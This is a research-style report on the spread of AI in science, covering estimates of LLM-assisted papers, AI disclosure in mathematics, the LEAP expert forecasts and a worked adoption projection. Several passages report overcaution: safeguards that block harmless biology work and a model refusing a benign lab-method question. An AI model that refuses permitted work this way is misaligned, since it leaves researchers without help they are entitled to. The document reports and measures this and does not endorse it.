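Suppose a word appears in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. Extending that trend gives 13% in 2024. If the word actually appears in 18% that year, the gap is five percentage points, so a model probably altered at least 5% of abstracts. For the word "potential", the actual gap was 5.2 points. The gap was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words. Kobak and colleagues therefore concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

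This is a lower bound for two reasons. Some abstracts that went through a model contain none of the words, and others would have contained one anyway. In an August 2026 update, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second problem with a tighter bound on the share of assisted papers, β:

β ≥ (p − q)/(1 − q)

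They expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50% did. Only the 67% expected not to contain it could show an increase, so the lower bound on the share of assisted abstracts is 0.17/0.67 = 25%, not 17%. They also chose groups of words so common that almost every assisted paper should contain at least one, and then treated the bound as an estimate of the true share.

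The new method gives an estimate of 31% for assisted abstracts in 2024, more than twice the earlier bound, but it covers only open-access papers with a standard set of sections. For the full text of those papers, the estimate rises from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% for December 2025. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, these yearly figures imply a growth rate k of about 1.3, almost twice the 0.69 from the survey of research and publication tasks.

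These estimates depend heavily on the expected frequency, which nobody can observe after 2022. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a set of words that appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If the expected frequency for 2025 is also 83%, the formula gives 71%. If scientists had begun to pick up chatbot vocabulary in their own writing, raising the expected frequency to 88%, it would give 58%. The researchers think such changes are small and slow compared with the effect of direct editing.

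The country estimates for 2025 range from 28% of papers in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea. Differences in detection may explain part of this gap. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the telltale words.

Authors seem to be learning to avoid the words that mark model-assisted prose. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted these marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers and used 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model to measure how assisted prose differs from the rest. The excess of marker words in assisted prose fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026. Assuming a constant excess would make this drop look like a decline in use. Saad and Ting instead let the excess change over time, and they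 estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 were assisted. Other assumptions about the expected frequency of marker words raise the estimate to as much as 80%, and it is at least 36% in all their checks.

### Estimates for other fields

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce scientific text, then found the mixture of human and machine sentences that best matched the word frequencies in real papers. They estimated that by September 2024, models had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts, 18% in electrical engineering and 7.7% in mathematics. The mathematics estimate was already 2.5% just before ChatGPT came out, which must be error, so the real increase was closer to five percentage points.

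These shares look low partly because they are shares of sentences, not abstracts. If half of all abstracts contain machine-written text and it makes up 40% of the sentences in each, the method gives 20%. The method also leaves out simple spelling and grammar corrections, which many scientists use chatbots for.

Newer figures across fields come from less established methods. unslop (2026), which makes an AI-text detector, scored 12,750 full papers from arXiv, the preprint server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use most. It flagged about a third of new ones. The detector wrongly flags 0.4% of human papers and catches 85% of machine-written ones, so a flagged share of 33% implies a true share of

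(0.33 − 0.004)/(0.85 − 0.004) = 39%

if the error rates still hold for today's models. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, puts AI writing at 25% to 50% of working papers by summer 2026.

| Field | Period | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | September 2024 | 22.5% | Sentences in abstracts | Liang and colleagues |
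| Mathematics | September 2024 | 7.7% | Sentences in abstracts | Liang and colleagues |
| Biomedicine | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Abstracts | Kobak and colleagues |
| Biomedicine | 2024 | 52% | Full papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Astronomy | 2025 | 54% | Full papers | Saad and Ting |
| Biomedicine | December 2025 | 89% | Full papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Economics | Summer 2026 | 25–50% | Working papers | Goldsmith-Pinkham |

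None of these figures separates the use of models for writing from their use in the research itself. In biomedicine, signs of model use are also least common in the sections that describe the research. Holzwarth and colleagues examined random 255-word passages from December 2025 and found such signs in 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections.

### Why surveys gave higher figures

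Surveys long suggested far more use of language models than analyses of text did. Liao and colleagues, cited by Trišović, surveyed 816 researchers between November 2023 and April 2024, and 81% reported using language models. At that time, the excess-word method could find traces of them in only about an eighth of biomedical abstracts.

Much of the gap arose because the survey question was broad. In the same survey, 50% of researchers had used a model to fix grammar or rephrase text, and 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from ideas. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a statistical test counts towards the 81%, but that use can't be detected in an abstract. Texts also lag behind surveys because of publication delays.

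The lower bound accounts for most of the rest. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 52% for full papers in 2024 is close to the 50% who fixed grammar or rephrased text with a model. The match is partly luck, because a survey counts people and the text method counts papers. If each of three authors has an independent 40% chance of using a model on their part of a paper, the share of papers with some machine-assisted text is

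1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Estimates from texts can therefore be higher than those from surveys, and they now are. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which just over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used models to help them write, while the full-text estimate for that year is 77%. They suspect that some people also use models more than they admit.

Very few authors disclose in their papers that they used a language model. Saad and Ting found a disclosure in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, or one for every 66 papers with a trace of such use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found only 76 disclosures in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of the journals had clear rules on disclosure. Biologists posting preprints seem more open. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized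 AI tools*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged a language model, almost as many as acknowledged specialist tools like AlphaFold. A count of disclosures depends on authors' willingness to disclose as well as on how many of them use the models.

### Mathematics in 2026

Until recently, mathematics looked like a slow adopter. The text estimates had barely risen by late 2024. That year, 2.1% of mathematics papers used a foundation model, and use was growing by about 20% a year. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of 3% for 2026.

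Disclosures have since risen very quickly. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI was 4% in April and 25% in August. In mid-September, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 preprints posted during one week in classical analysis and representation theory. Some 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and another 5% only for language, typesetting or figures. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

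The rise from April to August corresponds to a logistic growth rate of about 6.2 a year, nearly five times the rate for biomedical writing. Extending that curve to late November gives about 65%, so growth had slowed somewhat by then if the counts are comparable. The contributions also vary greatly in size, and in August only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

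Some of the increase could come from researchers disclosing their AI use more often. The disclosed share is the share of papers that used AI multiplied by the disclosure rate among those papers. If use and the disclosure rate both rose from 20% to 50% between April and August, the disclosed share would rise about sixfold, from 4% to 25%, while use rose only two and a half times.

Mathematicians had reasons to become more open about using AI over that period. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, recommends that they disclose their tools. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists this first among its recommendations for individual researchers. However, *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it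 to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper for fear of being judged.

De Bie's count puts the true share of papers that used AI for the mathematics between 35%, if none of the 56% without a statement did, and 91%, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is far above anything the earlier data suggested, so a large part of the change must be real. The count covers only two subfields, and De Bie made it the week after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which may have prompted some authors to add a statement. Compulsory disclosure would give better data. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer plans to require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026, but the disclosed share may then jump again even if use stays the same.

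### Why mathematicians moved so fast

The models had become more capable, but access had hardly changed, since mathematicians could use ChatGPT from the day it opened. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began to try them. About 16 months after the contest, half of new papers disclosed AI contributions.

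A gradual improvement in a model can produce a sudden change in behaviour because people have to check its answers. Suppose a correct answer saves s hours of work, checking any answer takes c hours, and the model is right with probability P. Asking it is worthwhile on average if

P > c/s

If a proof saves ten hours and takes one hour to check, the model has to be right more than 10% of the time to save time overall. At 5%, a mathematician loses half an hour per attempt on average, and at 20% gains an hour. An improvement from 5% to 20%, which might look modest on a benchmark, therefore makes the model worth using for everyone with that kind of problem at once.

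The same formula explains why ease of checking matters so much. If a chemist needs eight hours at the bench to test a suggestion that would save ten, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time. Mathematicians can check an argument at their desks, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that software can verify mathematical answers automatically. Mathematicians also need no laboratory, so a result can go from a chatbot to a preprint in weeks. The main results in theoretical computer science are also proofs, so a forecaster should expect a similar pace there.

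The threshold makes the timing of adoption hard to predict from earlier use. While P is below c/s, sensible people don't adopt the model, so the curve looks flat however quickly the model is improving. Comparing how often a model solves a field's own problems with how long its answers take to check would have given more warning than the adoption data did, though it still wouldn't show much about how long people take to notice that the threshold has passed.

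### Coding agents as a route to specialist models

Chatbots can also speed the spread of other models. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run programs on a user's instructions. A biologist who wants to use an open protein-design model can ask an agent to install it. The agent reads the model's documentation, downloads the software and weights, converts the biologist's files to the right format and does a test run. If the run fails, it uses the error message to correct the code and tries again. Previously, the biologist needed programming skill or had to wait for someone to build a simple interface, such as ColabFold for AlphaFold 2. With an agent, non-programmers may be able to use a model even if nobody builds an interface for it.

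According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's spring survey, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), general coding agents had made the code of biological tools more accessible than dedicated scientific agents had in mid-2025. This judgement is based on expert interviews and doesn't show how many more biologists now run such tools.

Scientists who use agents still need suitable hardware, permission to use the weights, and laboratory skill, and they still have to judge the output. NTI describes a randomized trial in which language models, as of mid-2025, gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory tasks. Evidence on how many tasks people completed leaned towards a benefit but was inconclusive. Another study found substantial help with biology tasks on a computer.

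Providers' restrictions slow this route in biology. Experts told NTI that safeguards often block harmless work. Some had also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI might have become more cautious. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, with a plug-in that connects Codex to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The plug-in removes much of the technical work, but scientists can get the model only through a trusted-access programme, whose early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

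Even rare refusals can disrupt a long job. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 5% of steps and a job has ten steps, the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

assuming that refusals are independent. The biologist may be able to rephrase the request or do that step by hand, but someone with little programming skill, who gains most from an agent, is also the least able to work around it. A mathematician with the same subscription would rarely meet the problem, so forecasts for the two fields need different assumptions about permission even when the model and its price are identical. Biologists whom a provider turns away can run an agent on an open model instead. For computational work, the restriction then costs them roughly the lag of open models, plus the effort of setting one up.

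## The LEAP panel: expert forecasts of AI in scientific papers by 2030

In the late summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would engage with AI in 2030. The typical expert expected about 30%, up from about 3% in 2022. Unlike most predictions about AI in science, this forecast has a fixed date, a defined measure and a plan for checking it.

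### Who sits on the panel

The institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. About 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions, as do 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments.

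None of the four expert groups is made up of people who work in the fields the science question covers. So the panel probably knows more about how AI models will develop than about how a hospital researcher chooses a method.

Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it, or seven to nine minutes per question. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. It awards the accuracy prizes with proper scoring rules, which make honesty the best strategy. One such rule, for yes-or-no questions, sets a penalty of

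(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for answering 70%, but 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%.

The experts who replied differed somewhat from those the institute invited. Of those who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues gave under-represented groups more weight to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if economists interested in AI replied more often than other economists.

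### What counts as engaging with AI

The question relies on the keyword search by Duede and colleagues, which labels a paper "AI-engaged" if its abstract contains a listed term. They built the list in several steps:

1. They wrote down a few obvious terms, such as "machine learning".
2. They used word2vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, to find the ten closest terms to each one in a large collection of AI papers.
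3. AI experts removed ambiguous terms and added missing ones. "ML", for instance, can also mean millilitre.
4. They repeated the search and the review twice more.

The count therefore includes papers that only discuss AI and misses those that use it without saying so in the abstract.

Across all 20 fields, the engaged share grew by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022, which Duede and colleagues round to a thirteenfold increase. It ended at nearly 9%, so it must have started at about 0.6%. The overall figure includes computer science, where AI is a subject of research. Physics and medicine had reached only 3% by 2022, and materials science 2%.

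The institute will settle the question with an updated version of the study if one appears by the end of January 2031. Otherwise, it will repeat the search or commission someone to do so. The keyword list is not public, and because it was written for papers up to 2022, it may lack the names of later models and methods. The result could therefore depend on whether the people who repeat the search update it.

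### The forecasts and the reasons behind them

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers collected from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

| Field | Share in 2022 | Expert median for 2030 | Middle half of experts | Public median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3% | 25% | 15–50% | 20% |
| Materials science | 2% | 30% | 15–60% | 20% |
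| Medicine | 3% | 30% | 20–50% | 24% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected more engagement than the public did. The experts disagreed widely, with a tenth forecasting less than 10% and another tenth more than 70%.

Experts with high forecasts often pointed to the recent trend and noted that the 2022 figures predated ChatGPT. One added that papers lag behind research, so the 3% figure understated the work already under way in 2022. Others expected growth from AI's existing uses in medical imaging and materials discovery, from new funding, and from publishers' rules on disclosing AI use.

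Some experts with low forecasts doubted that scientists would use AI so widely, citing unreliable models, older researchers' reluctance, and privacy rules in medicine. They also pointed out that many medical papers are observational studies or trial reports, for which conventional statistics may work better.

Other low forecasts came from people who expected AI to become so common that scientists would stop mentioning it in abstracts, just as they don't mention using a computer. One wrote that "every researcher will be using AI by 2030" but doubted that much of this use would show up in abstracts.

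Experts with very different expectations about AI use can give the same forecast. Suppose one expert thinks 90% of medical papers will use AI and a sixth of those will mention it in the abstract. Another thinks only 20% will use it but three-quarters of those will mention it. Both would answer 15%. The median therefore doesn't show how much use the panel expects, because each answer also depends on how often the expert thinks papers that use AI will say so in the abstract.

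The ranges in the table also show only how much the experts' best guesses differ. For this question, the institute did not ask how unsure each expert was. On questions where it did, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. If the same split applies here, the full range should be wider than the range of best guesses by a factor of

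√(1/0.51) = 1.4

Applying this factor to the log-odds, which keeps the results between 0% and 100%, widens a middle range of 15–50% to about 11–59%. This rough estimate suggests that even a forecaster who fully trusts the panel should give the outcome only about an even chance of falling within the wider range.

### From 3% to 30% in eight years

A rise from 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2030 requires yearly growth of

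(30/3)^(1/8) − 1 = 33%

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% needs a growth rate of

k = [ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.03/0.97)] / 8 = 0.33 a year

The table compares this path with others that start from 3% and end at the public's median or at the edges of the experts' middle range. Where two figures appear, the first assumes steady percentage growth and the second a logistic curve.

| Share in 2030 | Yearly growth needed | Logistic rate k | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
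|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22% | 0.22 | 5.5–5.6% | 6.7–6.9% |
| 20% | 27% | 0.26 | 6.1–6.3% | 7.7–8.1% |
| 30% | 33% | 0.33 | 7.1–7.7% | 9.5–10.3% |
| 50% | 42% | 0.43 | 8.6–10.2% | 12–15% |

LEAP describes the expert forecast as roughly five times faster yearly progress than between 1985 and 2022. That comparison exaggerates the change, because most of the earlier growth came after 2015. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts with high forecasts noted that the share had roughly tripled in all three fields between 2018 and 2022. Two more triplings by 2030 would take physics and medicine from 3% to 27%. The expert medians are 25% and 30%, so the panel's central forecast for these two fields is close to a continuation of the recent trend. The experts went well beyond the trend only in materials science, where two more triplings would take the share from 2% to 18%.

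Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts AI at 5.8% to 8.8% of research output in 2025, depending on the field, up from less than 1% in 2010. This range helps little in choosing between the forecasts. The path to 30% runs through the middle of it, but it also includes most of the 2025 figures on the paths to 20% and 50%, and its lower end is close to the path to 15%.

The match with the 30% path could also be a coincidence, because the two sources cover different sets of fields. Stanford HAI divides the natural sciences into physical, life and earth sciences, while LEAP's question covers physics, materials science and medicine.

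Growth rates are easier to compare than levels, as long as each source keeps its definition fixed. Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. If that growth continued and the total number of papers stayed the same, AI's share would reach 18% to 28% by 2030. If the total grew by 4% a year, the share would reach 15% to 23%. On these projections, the public's forecast of about 20% looks at least as good as the experts' 30%, though one year of growth is weak evidence for a five-year projection.

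### Whether 2026 makes the forecast look low

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year after the survey.

This does not by itself show that the panel was far too cautious, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The wording of the question also lowered some forecasts. It required credible reports from the institute that awards the prizes, and the institute's rules impose a wait of at least two years after publication. Many experts with low forecasts therefore considered the early dates almost impossible, however good AI became.

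Other evidence suggests that forecasters have been too cautious about AI. Murphy and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament significantly underestimated the progress AI would make by 2025. The panel's superforecasters have since raised their expectations. In the first survey, they most often rated "technology of the decade", comparable to social media, as the most likely outcome for AI by 2040. By the eighth survey it was "technology of the century", a level that includes electricity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

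However, forecasters can underestimate what AI will do without underestimating how many abstracts will mention it. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by November 2026. But LEAP did not ask about mathematics, and authors can disclose AI use outside the abstract.

In the *PLOS One* articles from 2020 to 2024 that Castro-Torres and colleagues examined, about 37 abstracts mentioned AI methods for every 100 papers that used them. At that ratio, roughly 81% of papers would have to use AI for 30% of abstracts to mention it. The ratio had risen from about 20 per 100 in earlier articles, whereas some of the low forecasts assumed it would fall. It could still fall once AI becomes as ordinary as statistical software.

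The forecast of 30% by 2030 still looks reasonable for the keyword count, but it now looks low for the share of papers that will use AI somewhere in the research. The advances of 2026 make the upper half of the experts' range more plausible, but the 26% growth in 2025 points towards the lower half. Counts for 2026 should be more informative than those for 2025. If the original keyword search found AI in about 7% of medical papers for 2026, the 30% forecast would look too high, and if it found 13% or more, the forecast would look too low.

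### What expert judgement adds

For physics and medicine, a simple extrapolation would have come close to the panel's median. The experts' explanations are more useful than the median because they identify changes that extrapolation would miss. Publishers' disclosure rules could raise the count without any change in research, and the habit of leaving AI out of abstracts could lower it. A forecaster can watch for both and adjust the projection before the effect is visible in the yearly totals.

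Experts can also forecast when there is no trend to extend. For a model that came out last month, they can consider its price, its terms of access and the problems it solves. The panel doesn't yet provide evidence of how accurate such judgements are, because its science question will not resolve until 2031.

Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups on questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. The result is therefore unlikely to depend heavily on the mix of professions. But this agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because all the groups saw the same background data and could share the same error. For the science question, those data ended in 2022, so panelists had to guess how much had changed in the three years since.

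Even experts and survey designers can misunderstand what a question measures. The institute excluded a question about AI in schools because too many people had misread it. The panel's best-known dispute concerned three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A critic commenting on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, objected that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

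A share of votes is not a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 23% but give that scenario almost no chance of winning the vote. The critic also pointed out that the scenario that best matches events may still describe them poorly. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

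This error did not affect the science question, for which forecasters gave a percentage of papers directly. Readers could still misread "AI-engaged" as meaning that scientists used AI in their research. Duede and colleagues also found that in 16 of the 20 fields, AI-engaged papers became less similar in content to the field's other papers between 1985 and 2020. A rising share of AI-engaged papers may therefore come partly from specialists who write a distinct kind of paper, while most of their colleagues work as before.

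LEAP asked only about 2030, so its forecasts also give little information about the ceiling, the share of papers that could eventually engage with AI. The rate of 0.33 assumes a ceiling of 100%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 40% and a rate of 0.45 would also pass through 3% in 2022 and 30% in 2030. By 2035, the first curve would reach 69% and the second only 39%.

The forecast is even less informative about the spread of one particular model, because researchers can replace an old model with a new one without changing the number of AI-engaged papers. By the stricter measure of adoption, about 1% of medical papers used a foundation model in 2024. On the path to 30% in 2030, the AI-engaged share in 2024 would be about 5.5%. If the ratio between the two measures stayed the same, about 5.5% of medical papers would use a foundation model in 2030. A model with a tenth of that use would appear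 in about 0.55% of medical papers. It could gain or lose most of its users without visibly changing the figure that the panel was asked to forecast.

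## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked projection

The units for measuring spread differ across the seven cases, so the table supports only rough comparisons. "Wide use" can mean anything from beginners being able to perform a technique to half of a field's papers showing traces of chatbots.

| Case | Release route | First outside access | Wide use | Main barrier | Method | Main error |
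|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology techniques, 1937–2012 | Published method | 1 year (median) | 12–13 years to reach people with little skill or money (median) | Skill and equipment | Exponential regression | Leaves out failures and slow recent techniques |
| AlphaFold 2 | Open code and database | 8 months | 20–28% of new protein structures, about three years after the code | Many crystallographers already had a good starting structure | Logistic curve fitted to 18 months of data | Growth had probably begun to slow by then |
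| AlphaFold 3 | Website, then weights on request | Same day, with limits | No good count | Ban on commercial use | Months until an equivalent model | The lag runs from four months to about two years, depending on the task |
| GPT-3 | Hosted service | Hosted from 2020; 23 months for the weights of an equal model | No good count | Computing and expertise | Case history and cost estimates | Too much weight on computing budgets |
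| Foundation models in papers | Mostly open weights | Often at release | 1.5% of papers in 2024 | Fit with a field's data | Classified citations | Recent models have short records |
| Hosted chatbots | Hosted service | Launch day | Half of biomedical papers within about two years | Habit and reliability | Counts of excess words | Nobody can observe word use without chatbots |
| AI in abstracts by 2030 | Many models | Does not apply | 25–30% of papers expected in 2030 | Reliability, habit and privacy rules | Expert panel | Counts mentions of AI, not use |

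### Access comes quickly and routine use slowly

Outsiders usually got access to a tool within about a year. Even the 23-month wait for the weights of a model equal to GPT-3 was short compared with the time taken to reach the later milestones in Jackson and colleagues' study. Routine use took years in most cases, including some where the tool was free from the start. Chatbots used for writing were the exception, because scientists had little to learn and could check the result by reading it.

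How fast a model spreads depends as much on the tools for using it as on access to its weights. AlphaFold 2's code was free in July 2021, but most biologists needed the database or ColabFold before they could use the model. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that structural biologists worked more often with computer scientists after AlphaFold's release, but the estimated effect shrank from 2022 to 2024. The paper suggests that biologists needed computer scientists less because of simpler software, better tutorials and the AlphaFold 3 website. The website opened only in May 2024, so it can't explain the earlier part of the decline.

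### Laboratory work, checking and permission

The cases differ most in what a scientist has to do after the model produces an answer. Mathematicians can check a proof at their desks, but a biologist with a predicted structure often still has to run an experiment. This difference helps explain mathematicians' fast uptake in 2026.

The effect of AlphaFold 2 is weaker in work further removed from structure prediction. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had shifted toward the same proteins. A forecaster who counts drug projects would therefore date the model's spread much later than one who counts basic research papers.

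Even for laboratory work, the answer depends on the comparison. Hill and Stein report that the overall rate of experimental structure determination has hardly changed. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared 530,495 proteins whose predictions differed in quality. Deposits of experimental structures rose by 41% for proteins that usable predictions covered fully. Both results could be true if laboratories shifted their effort toward those proteins. If they used to solve 100 structures in each of two groups and then solved 117 in one and 83 in the other, the first group would be 41% ahead with no increase in the total. But Mohnen and Gans conclude that experimental activity did increase, so a shift in effort can't fully reconcile the two studies.

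The owner of a hosted product can also refuse particular requests. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes asking several models one question about a method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and all four open models answered. A molecular biologist graded the two best answers, both from open models, at 85% and the one from Opus 5 at 75%. One question graded by one person is weak evidence about quality, but the refusal is an example of harmless work being blocked, which experts described to NTI.

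### A projection for an imagined design model

A company has just finished training a generative model that designs enzymes. The field has 10,000 practitioners, and a forecaster wants to know when 1,000 of them will use the model in their projects. All the inputs in the table illustrate the method and are not estimates for a real model.

| Input | Illustrative value | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
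| Training to announcement | 3 months | OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four |
| Further delay if the model is open | 0 months (probability 0.5) | RFD4-Proteina |
| Further delay if it is restricted and others reproduce it | 6 months (probability 0.3) | AlphaFold 3 |
| Further delay if the company withholds it | 23 months (probability 0.2) | GPT-3 |
| Users when access begins | 1% of the field, or 100 people | None |
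| Ceiling | 40% of the field, or 4,000 people | None |
| Growth rate k | 1.5 or 0.8 a year | 1.3 for biomedical writing, 0.69 in a survey of research tasks |

The logistic equation gives the time to grow from a starting share F₀ to a target share F under a ceiling L:

t = (1/k) × ln[F(L − F₀) / (F₀(L − F))]

With F₀ = 0.01, F = 0.10 and L = 0.40, this becomes

t = (1/k) × ln[(0.10 × 0.39) / (0.01 × 0.30)] = (ln 13)/k = 2.565/k

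Uptake takes 1.71 years (20.5 months) at a growth rate of 1.5 and 3.21 years (38.5 months) at a rate of 0.8. The forecaster then adds the three months before the announcement and the delay on each route.

| Release route | Probability | Months from training to access | Months to 1,000 users, k = 1.5 | Months to 1,000 users, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.5 | 3 | 23.5 | 41.5 |
| Restricted, then reproduced | 0.3 | 9 | 29.5 | 47.5 |
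| Withheld | 0.2 | 26 | 46.5 | 64.5 |
| Mean | | 9.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 |

The mean at the faster rate is

0.5 × 23.5 + 0.3 × 29.5 + 0.2 × 46.5 = 29.9 months

About two-thirds of that time comes after practitioners have access.

Probabilities by date are more useful than a mean. If the forecaster considers the two growth rates equally likely, the chance of reaching 1,000 users is 25% by month 24, 40% by month 36 and 90% by month 48. The jump between months 36 and 48 is large partly because the forecast uses only two growth rates. A full range of rates would spread it out.

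All these paths assume the model succeeds. If four in ten such models never attract 1,000 users, the three probabilities fall to 15%, 24% and 54%. The forecast then has no finite mean, because some waits never end.

The release probabilities are invented too, but we can compare them with data. Trišović and colleagues classify 48% of their 1,629 foundation models as open and 8.6% as restricted. Developers never released another 26%, and the researchers could not find documentation for the rest. Leaving out the undocumented models gives probabilities of 58% for open, 10% for restricted and 31% for unreleased, and the means rise only slightly, to about 31 and 49 months. That calculation still assumes somebody will match each unreleased model within 23 months, which is doubtful for a model in a small field.

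### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and gives the effect on the mean.

| Change | Effect at k = 1.5 | Effect at k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 10 users instead of 100 | +19 months | +35 months |
| Start with 200 users | −6 | −11 |
| Company certain to withhold the model | +17 | +17 |
| Company certain to open it | −6 | −6 |
| Withheld model matched after 10 months instead of 23 | −3 | −3 |
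| Ceiling of 12% | +12 | +22 |
| Ceiling of 20% | +3 | +6 |
| Ceiling of 80% | −1 | −2 |

Slowing growth from 1.5 to 0.8 a year adds 18 months. Before the company announces its terms, the release route adds almost as much uncertainty as the growth rate (standard deviations of 8.7 and 9.0 months, if the two growth rates are equally likely). The announcement settles much of the uncertainty about the route, but the growth rate stays uncertain until the forecaster has at least a year of data.

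The growth rate is also the input that varies most between cases. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic rate of 0.25 a year to nine years of company surveys on AI use, and assumes 0.85 for AI agents. The enzyme model would need more than ten years of access to reach 1,000 users at a rate of 0.25, but only five months at 6.2, the rate from mathematicians' disclosures in 2026. The mathematicians' rate is a poor guide for enzyme designers, who have to make and test what the model proposes. Even so, a range of 0.8 to 1.5 is narrow.

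The number of initial users matters as much as the growth rate, but it is easy to overlook because small numbers look unimportant. At the faster rate, growing from 10 users to 100 takes almost as long as growing from 100 to 1,000. A forecaster can estimate the initial number from first-month sign-ups or from the number of laboratories that already use the company's previous model. A good web form on the first day could add more initial users than any later improvement.

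The ceiling has little effect here because the target of 1,000 users is far below a ceiling of 4,000. Raising the ceiling to 8,000 saves only a month or two. The ceiling can dominate a forecast for a quarter or half of a field, and it matters more for a target of 3,000 users. At the faster rate, the mean time to reach that target is 47 months with a 40% ceiling and 40 months with an 80% ceiling, while a field with a 20% ceiling never reaches it.

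Ceilings can also rise, because a new wave of a technology can have uses that the previous one lacked. A single logistic curve keeps the old limit, which is the usual mistake that *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls "low ceiling bias." The study proposes three overlapping logistic curves for AI in companies, each with its own ceiling. In the enzyme example, a later version that also predicts how well a design will survive heat might attract industrial chemists who had no use for the first one. If it does, the forecaster should add a second curve for them. Raising the ceiling earlier would count on an improvement that may never come.

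### Testing forecasts of spread

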